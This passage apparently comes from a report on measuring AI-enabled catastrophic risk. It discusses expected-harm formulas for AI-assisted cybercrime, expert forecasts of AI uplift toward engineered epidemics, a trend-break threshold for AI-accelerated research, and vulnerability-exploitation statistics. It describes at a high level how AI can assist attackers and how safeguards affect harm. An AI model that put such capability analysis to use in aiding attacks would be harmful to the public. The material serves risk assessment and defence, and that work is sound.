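The calculation also counts only extra attempts. In the payment systems example, it would include the $15 million of harm from the 500 additional attempts but leave out the other $10 million, which arises because the original 1,000 attempts succeed more often. If existing criminals also reached the success rates that the paper assumes for the six less sophisticated types of attack, the total would be about $164 billion.

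The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders, so the result is too high. If AI defences prevented half the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $43 billion.

The paper next estimates how the added harm depends on who can use the AI model, and repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest plausible costs of cybercrime.

| Who can use the AI model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
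|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| The public, online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The public, online, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

The paper compares these figures with $1 billion, the threshold in California's AI law. The comparison is loose because the law concerns a single incident, while the table gives a year's total from mostly small crimes. The estimate for public access exceeds $1 billion in every column. The estimate for access limited to approved customers stays below $1 billion, but only if the approval process excludes criminals as well as the paper assumes, and nobody has measured how well it does.

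Because so much is uncertain, the paper bases its proposed safety threshold on whether an AI model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, rather than on the dollar figures. Companies would strengthen their safeguards once a model could do this. No model from before 2026 had done so.

### Which inputs are data

Both projects have some data on cybercrime and on AI test scores, but they rely on judgement for the connection between the two.

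| Input | SaferAI's ransomware scenario | *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without AI | Industry surveys and past cases, with judgement filling the gaps | Published estimate of the total; its division into ten types is an assumption |
| AI test scores | Data | Data |
| Extra attempts because of AI | Experts' judgement | Assumption |
| Chance of success with AI | Experts' judgement, given a test score | Test result for two types of attack, assumptions for eight |
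| Harm per success with AI | Experts' judgement | Assumption that AI doesn't change it |
| Effect of safeguards | Assumption that attackers get round them | Assumption |
| Defenders' response to AI | Assumption that there is none | Assumption that there is none |

To account for uncertainty, SaferAI asks for a range for every input and carries these ranges through to the result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses single values, so its $67.9 billion estimate has no confidence interval. The tenfold uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime alone would make any such interval very wide.

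### Why biology gets no number

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same formula to biological weapons but gives no estimate of harm. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that N is close to zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is a hypothetical number of deaths. Experts can forecast epidemics, but they have no records of past attacks to check their estimates of each stage against, whereas analysts can correct a poor estimate of cybercrime when new records of break-ins arrive.

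Biology tests are also less complete than cybersecurity tests. The paper reports finding no biology test that covers the whole path to an attack, that several companies accept, and that AI models haven't already mastered. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Claude Opus 4 multiplied the experts' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

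It is also unclear how much AI raises the risk by helping with the easier stages. Suppose a project has three stages, with chances of success of 90%, 90% and 1%, so that the whole project succeeds 0.81% of the time. If AI made the first two stages certain, that would rise only to 1%. But if there were three independent ways to complete the hardest stage, each with a 1% chance, and a group could try them all, that stage would succeed about 3% of the time. According to the paper, an analyst who treats such a stage as a single obstacle will underestimate the risk, and laboratory automation is likely to make some of the practical stages easier.

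The missing evidence is expert estimates for each stage, with ranges, like those SaferAI collected for ransomware. Once those estimates exist, the paper would set a threshold based on whether AI could plausibly double the chance of a successful attack, mainly by helping with the hardest stages.

### A trend-break test for AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could bring many other dangers sooner and leave defenders less time to prepare. This danger has no specific type of attack to put into the formula, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a threshold based on the pace of progress instead. A company crosses it if AI progresses at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months.

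The paper uses these numbers because they reconcile two companies' rules. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the usual rate for several months, and Anthropic's is twice the usual rate over a year. Three months at five times the usual rate produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at twice the usual rate produces 24 months' worth. Each total is 12 months more than the usual rate would produce in the same time.

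To measure progress, the paper uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The speed is the rise in a company's score divided by the time between two of its leading models:

speed = (new score − old score) ÷ (new date − old date)

The analyst then divides this speed by the trend rate from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the analyst kept adding recent models to the trend, its rate would rise as progress accelerated, and steady acceleration might never count as a break.

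Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so scores rose at a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier Claude models was 16.4 points a year. The newer rate is about 2.7 times the older one, well below the threshold of 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach that threshold.

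This test requires far fewer guesses than the cyber calculation, but it doesn't show why progress sped up. A company that bought many more chips could cross the threshold even if AI did none of its research. The paper argues that faster progress may justify more caution whatever its cause. The test also detects an acceleration only after it has happened. The trend in this example comes from just two models, so a different pair could give a different ratio.

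### The case for and against numbers

The main reason to put numbers on these risks is that they make disagreements visible. If one analyst estimates $45 million of harm from attacks on payment systems and another estimates $30 million, they may find that they disagree only about how often attacks succeed with AI, and can look for evidence on that. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. A company's claim that AI "significantly" raises a risk is hard to refute, but if the company predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded damage does not change, it has a clear reason to review its estimate, as Murray and colleagues point out.

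SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* gives nuclear power as a precedent. The American regulator published the first systematic study quantifying the risk of nuclear accidents in 1975, and after heavy criticism it partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year developed from such events. The precedent is encouraging, but nobody can measure how often a gang would succeed with an AI model that doesn't exist yet in the way that engineers can measure how often a valve fails.

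Critics object that the calculations look more precise than they are. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one reader argues that experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly, because multiplying narrow estimates hides the uncertainty about whether the formula is right. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, the reader adds, they must disagree with the model. SaferAI replies that older research favours narrow questions, and that experts who estimate a total may each be imagining a different attack. A single total also wouldn't show defenders where the risk comes from. SaferAI hasn't yet compared the two approaches but hopes to. Until somebody does, it makes sense to ask experts for both kinds of estimate and publish them all.

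Another objection is that the models omit too much. Nine scenarios can't represent all cybercrime, and AI may enable attacks that nobody has imagined. Murray and colleagues reply that they chose common and damaging attacks, but they accept that covering much more cybercrime would take many more models and that new kinds of threat need a different method. Their estimates therefore can't support a claim that the total risk is low.

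The most serious objection is that attackers and defenders adapt, so the harm can change even if the AI model and its test scores stay the same. In the payment systems example, the higher success rate might attract more criminals. If attempts rose to 2,000 instead of 1,500, the harm would be $60 million. If the companies responded by cutting the success rate to 1.5%, 1,500 attempts would cause only $22.5 million.

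SaferAI agrees that holding behaviour fixed is probably the biggest weakness of its models. It left out defenders' responses partly because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. Its models could include links between factors, such as profits attracting more attackers, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the results worse. SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents. Doing so could show whether leaving out these reactions makes the estimates too high or too low.

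## Judging catastrophes too rare to count

Analysts can compare a ransomware model with records of real attacks, but they have no such records for an engineered epidemic or a week-long blackout across nearly a third of the United States. *Extinction of the human species* explains that researchers depend mostly on experts' judgement for unprecedented events.

The best-known forecasts concern epidemics that people cause. The Forecasting Research Institute published some of these in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). (Large language models are the type of AI behind chatbots.) For the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028.

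| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, an annual risk of 0.3% means an average of 300 deaths a year, and a risk of 1.5% means 1,500.

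### What quiet years can show

Suppose a government wants to know whether the yearly risk of an epidemic is closer to 0.3% or 1.5%, and decides to wait and see. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n years without an epidemic is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of ten years without one is therefore 97% if the risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would, after ten such years, lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 86 ÷ (86 + 97), or 47%.

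| Quiet years | Chance if the risk is 0.3% | Chance if the risk is 1.5% | Probability that 1.5% is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 97% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 47% |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 35% |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 23% |
| 250 | 47% | 2% | 5% |

It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. The risk would also have to stay the same throughout, which is unlikely if it depends on AI. The government can't shorten the wait by counting earlier decades, before AI could help anyone cause a catastrophe, because the 1.5% applies only to a world with more capable AI.

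One epidemic would be much more informative. An epidemic is five times as likely in any given year if the higher figure is correct, so seeing one would raise the probability of that figure from 50% to 83%. It would then take about 130 years without an epidemic to bring the probability back to 50%. But a government that waits for this evidence will get it only after 100,000 people have died.

### A threshold that AI reached early

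Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the best virologists on the test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then compared the virologists with OpenAI's o3 model and found that the model had matched them by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

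The experts gave the 1.5% in answer to a conditional question, which differs from a causal one, so it isn't necessarily what they now think the risk is. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasting. An expert who expects AI to pass the test after 2030, when asked to imagine it passing in early 2026, may reasonably imagine that AI is advancing faster in every other way too. The 1.5% would then include dangers that have little to do with the test.

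Some months after AI had reached the threshold, the institute asked a different group about 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The two groups may have held different views, or some people in the second may not have known about the test result. Still, the evidence doesn't justify quoting 1.5% as the experts' current estimate.

### Updating a forecast with a trial

The later survey also tested how well participants could predict a result that would soon be known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026) what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists expected from the 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no significant advantage. The table gives their median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

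| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected AI to help, and the people who knew most about virology gave the forecasts furthest from the result. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

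Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Parry and colleagues then asked what a future trial would imply if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median estimate of the epidemic risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The total can rise less than fivefold because novices are only one source of danger, and the institute also counts accidental releases as human-caused. If a third of the 0.3% came from people like those in the trial and AI made them five times as successful, the risk from them would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. The other 0.2% would stay the same, for a total of 0.7%.

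It would take about 750 years without an epidemic to favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 0.7% by 20 to 1, while the trial lasted eight weeks. A trial can therefore change a forecast long before any epidemic could. However, it measures only what novices can do. The participants relied on their own judgement to get from 25% of novices succeeding to a yearly risk of 0.7%, and no trial has tested that step.

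The participants don't expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their median prediction for the group with AI was 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if they did so in 2030. These predictions could easily be too low, since people with similar backgrounds were wrong by about five years on the virology test.

They also disagreed widely about the epidemic itself. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then participants had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts, so some may just have moved towards the group.

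When experts disagree this much, the median can be a poor input for the expected-harm formula. If three equally credible experts estimate 0.01%, 0.3% and 3%, the median is 0.3% but the average is 1.1%. An analyst who can't tell which expert is right should use the average to calculate expected deaths and also report all three estimates.

### Near misses

Accidents that almost became disasters are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. If laboratories usually report ten infections among their staff each year, chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one year in 300. A sudden doubling would be a strong sign that something had changed, though the change might only be in how laboratories report infections.

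Estimating risk from near misses also requires an estimate of the share that would become disasters. With ten infections a year, the yearly risk of an epidemic is about 0.1% if one infection in 10,000 starts an epidemic, and about 1% if one in 1,000 does. That share is usually the least certain part of the calculation.

A recent case shows how hard it can be to interpret a near miss. In October 2026 a technician at a laboratory in Siberia died, reportedly of plague. Astral Codex Ten's *Top Forecasters On The Plague* quotes the forecasting team Sentinel, which put the chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months at 0.7%, citing antibiotics and the quick isolation of contacts. But some of its members thought the bigger question was whether the laboratory had been developing biological weapons. Russian authorities deny that there was a laboratory accident.

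The same death can thus count as evidence that containment works or as evidence that dangerous accidents still happen. Both may be true. (It reveals almost nothing about AI. For that, the relevant near misses would be failed attempts in which somebody had relied on an AI model.)

Accidents may have caused more disasters than the record shows. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) lists the 1977 Russian flu as a possible accidental release, and scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. If just one epidemic of the size in the survey had begun with an accident in the past 50 years, the record would suggest a risk of about 2% a year, well above the median expert's baseline.

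### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Analysts can also estimate the risk of a catastrophe step by step, as SaferAI did for ransomware. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives no estimate for biological weapons, but Righetti gives one for a narrow scenario in which a group of at most five people, without backing from a state or terrorist organisation, starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000.

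Righetti multiplies six quantities: how many people have a given level of education, what share of them could make a virus, what share nobody would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die. The estimates draw on past cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows the results, with 90% ranges in brackets.

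| | Baseline | With AI that coaches people in laboratory work and planning |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus without being stopped | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti's estimate | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

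In Righetti's model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, partly because the model assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to try than specialists are. A critic can challenge that assumption directly, but a survey answer of 1.5% includes no stated assumptions to challenge. The model's wide ranges still call for caution, because the low end of the range with the AI coach is no higher than the central estimate without it.

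The estimate also comes with a threshold for concern, set in advance. AI would have to enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus in a randomised trial, and also help people produce satisfactory attack plans. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the upper end of the confidence interval for AI's effect was 6.9 percentage points, on work easier than a whole project, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not meet the laboratory condition.

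The main danger of this method is treating the steps as independent when they aren't. Suppose a project has five steps and one person in ten can manage each of them. If the skills are unrelated, only one person in 100,000 can manage all five. But if anyone who manages the first step has a 50% chance at each of the others, about one person in 160 can. People who are good at one laboratory task are often good at the next, so multiplying average success rates can make a catastrophe look hundreds of times less likely than it is.

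### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

When small versions of a catastrophe have already happened, analysts can try to extrapolate from them, but the gap is large. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, July 2026) examines an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. Such an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a power grid has caused so far.

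The first known blackout caused by hackers gives a rough check on GovAI's figure. In December 2015, an attack on three Ukrainian companies cut power to hundreds of thousands of homes for six hours, according to the insurer Allianz (2026). If 250,000 homes lost power, the total was 1.5 million home-hours. A week without power for 40 million American homes, which house about 100 million people, would be 6.7 billion home-hours, or about 4,500 times as much. That is reasonably close to GovAI's figure, given how approximate these inputs are.

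Suppose an attack on the Ukrainian scale happens once every ten years. If attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, one 10,000 times larger would happen once in 100,000 years. If they become only three times rarer, it would happen about once in 800 years. Hackers have caused so few blackouts that nobody can tell which rule is closer to the truth, or whether any such rule holds across such a wide range of sizes.

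A very large attack may also differ in kind from a small one. GovAI finds no single technical obstacle to one. The main limit seems to be organisational, because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. A rise in small attacks would therefore be weak evidence that a catastrophe had become more likely, unless attackers were also getting better at running many operations at once.

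The states most capable of an attack that causes a $100 billion blackout may already be able to carry one out, and fear of retaliation probably restrains them outside wartime, so it is unclear how more capable AI would change the risk from them. AI good enough to let less skilled attackers cause such a blackout would probably create worse dangers elsewhere first. GovAI concludes that the scenario is a poor trigger for costly protections designed specifically against it, and suggests that attacks causing $10 billion of damage may be a more useful threshold.

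Focusing on an easier attack seems sensible because its warning signs should appear earlier. But if damage grows in proportion to disruption, even a $10 billion attack would be about 1,000 times larger than any on record, so analysts would still have to extrapolate far beyond past attacks.

The harm a blackout would cause is also uncertain. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts and found no significant civil unrest. It also points out that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. But no blackout caused by hackers has come close to GovAI's scenario, and a society that copes well with six hours without power may not cope with a week.

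### Can anyone check the forecasters?

If no epidemic occurs in the next ten years, a forecaster who estimated a 0.3% chance a year and one who estimated 1.5% will both look right, so critics can fairly ask why anyone should trust either. Righetti cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, which noted that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little information.

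One reply is to judge the forecasters by their answers to other questions. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* found that superforecasters remained highly accurate across hundreds of questions, two years in a row. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about 170 superforecasters and experts debated long-term dangers and then revised their predictions. Partly because of the superforecasters' record, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe probably the best available.

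But skill at predicting geopolitical events may not help much in distinguishing a 0.3% chance from a 1.5% chance. The institute acknowledges, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, that people tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until they are asked to think about it, and then to overestimate it. People answering a survey about epidemics have been asked to think about such a probability, so they may overestimate the risk.

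A better reply is to test the reasoning behind a forecast. The institute proposes that people who disagree about a catastrophe should agree in advance which shorter-term results would change their minds. The laboratory trial worked this way, and the forecasters did poorly, though superforecasters did less badly than the others. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, while participants in the earlier survey had expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. Because these errors are in opposite directions, an analyst can't correct the forecasts by moving them all up or down.

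Analysts could also ask forecasters about many different rare events and score the answers together. If a team gives 500 unrelated events a 1% chance each, about five should happen. If 15 happen, the team's estimates are almost certainly too low. AI forecasters could answer this many questions cheaply, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. However, they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and the biology surveys depend heavily on such questions.

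Others object that people who study catastrophes are likely to be those who already worry about them. The 2025 survey recruited some of its experts from AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks. Respondents at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of human extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, but *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* warns that the survey did not correct for who chose to respond. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on AI and biological danger was at an early stage and often speculative, so experts may have had little solid evidence to temper their fears.

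The 2022 tournament gives this objection some support. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biorisk expert put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.8%. For human extinction from the same cause, the medians were 1% for the experts and 0.01% for the superforecasters.

But concern doesn't explain everything. The same biorisk experts predicted fewer biological weapons attacks killing at least 100,000 people than the superforecasters did. In the 2025 survey the two groups largely agreed, and about three-quarters of the experts had experience of laboratory biology. The virologists' mistake about the trial doesn't look like alarm about AI either. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double. The virologists'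 main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their own work is to learn.

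## Detecting a change in real-world data

Cybercrime leaves records every day, so an analyst who suspects it has become more dangerous can look for the change directly. The year 2026 is a good test case. AI models became much better at finding flaws in software, companies published record numbers of flaws, and by the end of October some security firms were turning victims away. These events could mean that cyber risk rose, or only that people became more aware of it.

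A publicly disclosed software vulnerability normally receives an identifier in a worldwide list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and security staff call it a CVE. A CVE counts as exploited once somebody has seen attackers use it.

Definitions of a zero-day vary slightly. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report for The Record, counts only flaws that attackers use before the maker knows about them, while Google Threat Intelligence Group counts any flaw that attackers use before a fix is public. An n-day is a flaw that the maker has already disclosed and fixed, but that attackers can still use against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Prompt software updates therefore make a hospital much safer from n-days, but not from zero-days.

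The table lists four indicators of cyber risk, from the earliest to the latest.

| Indicator | What a rise may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Attackers have more to work with | Makers may simply be searching harder |
| Flaws exploited | Attackers are using more of them | One flaw may have one victim or ten thousand |
| Attacks on organisations | More victims | A brief intrusion counts as much as a closed hospital |
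| Insured losses | Attacks cost more in total | A few huge claims decide the result, and it arrives months late |

### Google's count of flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's study, published on 30 September 2026, covers the first two indicators from January 2025 to August 2026. The monthly disclosure count, which more than doubled between January and August 2026, comes from this study. According to Help Net Security, Google's analysts also recorded 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, while zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. As far as Google could see, attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

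Much of the growth in disclosures comes from people searching harder. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, is an extreme case. Each new version used to fix about 500 numbered flaws and now fixes nearly 2,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). The number has risen because people are using AI tools to search 40 million lines of code, some of them decades old, not because the software has become worse. Many of the flaws they find are minor.

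Linux kernel flaws also receive CVE numbers very easily. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* explains that any bug fix can qualify if the bug affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and 432 kernel flaws once appeared on the CVE list within two days. According to IlSoftware.it, Google counted about 5,000 kernel flaws over its study period and saw no zero-day attacks on any of them.

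A few large companies account for many of the other disclosures. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Oracle's July update repaired 1,449 flaws, against 309 a year earlier, and that one update to Google's Chrome browser repaired 433, against 11. Google itself had found 401 of the 433. A flaw that a company finds and repairs in its own product adds to the count even if no attacker learns of it in time to use it.

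The official list also misses many flaws. ITPro points out that cloud companies often repair their own servers without requesting a CVE number. Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with its most capable models, but only 126 had become CVEs when Infosecurity Magazine published *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. If companies started requesting numbers for everything, disclosures could double again without any change in the software or its attackers.

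The number of severe flaws is a somewhat better warning. The security company Rapid7 counted 8,539 disclosures of high or critical severity in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026). The number of new flaws with published demonstration code rose by 76%. Such code makes a flaw easier to test and to attack, so this number is closer to a measure of exploitation than a count of disclosures is, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked.

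The whole increase in the monthly rate of exploited flaws was among those Google's analysts rated High Risk. They give a flaw this rating if attackers could use it reliably, often on a wide scale, with no major obstacle. They recorded 28 exploited High Risk flaws in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly average rose from 2.3 to 9.4. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 99 other exploited flaws in 2025 and 66 in 2026, which is 8.25 a month in both periods. If Google had only begun to rate flaws more severely, flaws would have moved into the High Risk group without raising the total.

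Known flaws (n-days) seem to account for more of the growth than new ones (zero-days). If the total includes zero-days, as seems likely, they contributed about 3 of the 7 extra exploited flaws a month, and n-days the other 4. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and work out how to attack customers who haven't installed them.

Google has a commercial interest in these results. It sells threat intelligence (information about what attackers are doing), and its analysts recommend that organisations use it to decide which flaws to repair first. That's a reason to check Google's count against others, though not to dismiss it. Google also pointed out several weaknesses that make its findings less dramatic.

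### Testing whether the rise is more than chance

The two periods differ in length, so the comparison has to use monthly rates. Attackers exploited 127 flaws in 12 months of 2025, or 10.6 a month, and 141 in eight months of 2026, or 17.6 a month. The ratio is

(141 ÷ 8) ÷ (127 ÷ 12) = 1.67

so the rate rose by 67%. Chance affects both counts, and a simple formula gives the resulting uncertainty. It uses the logarithm of the ratio, because a doubling and a halving are equally large changes on that scale. If the events are independent, the standard error of the logarithm (its typical chance error) is

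√(1/127 + 1/141) = 0.122

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.24, in each direction on the log scale. On the original scale, the limits are the ratio divided by 1.27 and the ratio multiplied by 1.27, or about 1.3 and 2.1. The whole interval is well above 1, so by this calculation chance is a poor explanation for the rise.

But exploited flaws are not independent, because one group of attackers may use several in the same campaign, and a maker may announce several at once. Google itself warns about both effects.

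If exploited flaws always came in batches of four, the 127 flaws of 2025 would amount to only about 32 independent events, and the 141 of 2026 to about 35. The standard error would double, and the interval would run from 1.03 to 2.7. With batches of five, it would run from 0.97 to 2.8 and no longer rule out that nothing changed. Nobody has published the true batch size, but an analyst with the monthly counts could estimate it by checking how much more they vary than counts of independent events would.

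The number of zero-days in August 2026 is one clue. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported 22 that month, compared with an average of 11 a month from January to August, so the other seven months averaged about 9.4. If zero-days were independent and kept arriving at that rate, fewer than one month in 1,000 would have 22 or more. Either zero-days come in clusters or something changed in August, and one month of data isn't enough to tell which.

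The result also depends heavily on the period chosen. The monthly rate of zero-days is about 1.4 times that of 2025 with August included, and about 1.2 times without it. Without August, the interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.6 even if the events are independent, so a report that stopped in July would have found no clear rise.

The baseline year matters just as much. Google tracked 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*. The 2026 rate of 11 a month is 69% above that of 2024 but only 32% above that of 2023, so an analyst could choose a year to make the increase look alarming or modest. Analysts can avoid suspicion of doing this by choosing the periods before seeing the figures, or by reporting comparisons with all three years.

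An annual average can also hide a trend. Suppose 60 of the 127 flaws exploited in 2025 came in the last four months, a rate of 15 a month. The rate in 2026 would then be only 18% higher than in those four months, but more than double the rate in the first eight. An AI model released after the rise began couldn't have started it.

One bias makes the 2026 figure too low. Greig describes the count as flaws both disclosed and exploited within the period. Attackers had only a few weeks to exploit flaws disclosed in August 2026, but up to a year to exploit those disclosed in 2025. Attackers will exploit some of the August flaws later, which would raise the final total for those eight months above 141.

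### Three counts of exploited flaws

Other organisations count exploited flaws, and their results differ widely. The US government and the security company VulnCheck each keep a catalogue.

| Who counts | 2025 | 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | Up 67% |
| VulnCheck | 884 | Nearly 500 by the end of June | Up about 13% |
| US government | – | – | No rise by late July |

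VulnCheck's count for 2025 was already 15% higher than for 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). The first half of 2026 therefore looks like part of an existing trend in VulnCheck's catalogue, although 2026 looks like a break from the trend in Google's data.

The definitions explain part of the difference. VulnCheck counts any flaw if evidence of its exploitation first appeared during the period, however old the flaw is. If attackers used the same 100 flaws as before but exploited each one sooner after disclosure, more would be disclosed and exploited in the same year. A count like Google's would therefore rise, while VulnCheck's would rise much less. VulnCheck did find that the median time from disclosure to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

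But this can't be the whole explanation. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue within 31 days of disclosure in the first half of 2026, a level Infosecurity Magazine describes as steady. The share that attackers had exploited by the day of disclosure fell from 29% to 23%. The median may have dropped partly because the number of new flaws grew so much. If more of the flaws attackers can choose from are recent, their typical target will be more recent even if they work no faster.

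The sources' data also end at different times. VulnCheck's figures end in June and the news about the government's catalogue dates from late July, so neither includes the busy month of August. If the increase came mostly in late summer, all three sources could be accurate for the periods they cover.

VulnCheck counted seven times as many exploited flaws as Google in 2025, and a third of those it listed in early 2026 were in systems for managing website content. A company that runs its own website on such a system should give VulnCheck's count more weight. A government worried about the most dangerous attacks should probably give more weight to Google's high-risk group. Averaging the three results would answer neither question. (VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so a calm result is, if anything, against its interest.)

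### What an AI company sees

These counts don't show how attackers use AI, but the companies that run AI models can observe some of this use. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the AI contributed, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

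If each half contained about 416 accounts, the rise of 22.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The selection of accounts is a larger problem, because Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail about what the user had done. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The result is also a share, which can rise without any increase in dangerous users. Suppose Anthropic catches 300 accounts in the first half, 100 of them at medium risk or higher. In the second half it again catches 100 such accounts, but only 78 low-risk ones instead of 200, because beginners have moved to models that anyone can download. The share at medium risk or higher rises from 33% to 56%.

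Guru and colleagues also looked at what the users asked for. Requests for help with building malicious software and with phishing became less common, while requests that implied the user was already inside somebody's network became more common. This supports the view that attackers are using AI for later stages of an attack. But the shift was modest. The relevant activities changed by 6% to 12%, and only 54 of the 832 users asked for help moving between machines within a network.

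Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so that an account can still stand out when one part is missing. For example, a user who builds working malicious software but has no known victim can score highly. Adding them makes sense for a team deciding which accounts to investigate. But because a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded, the average score can't replace P, the chance of success, in the expected-harm formula.

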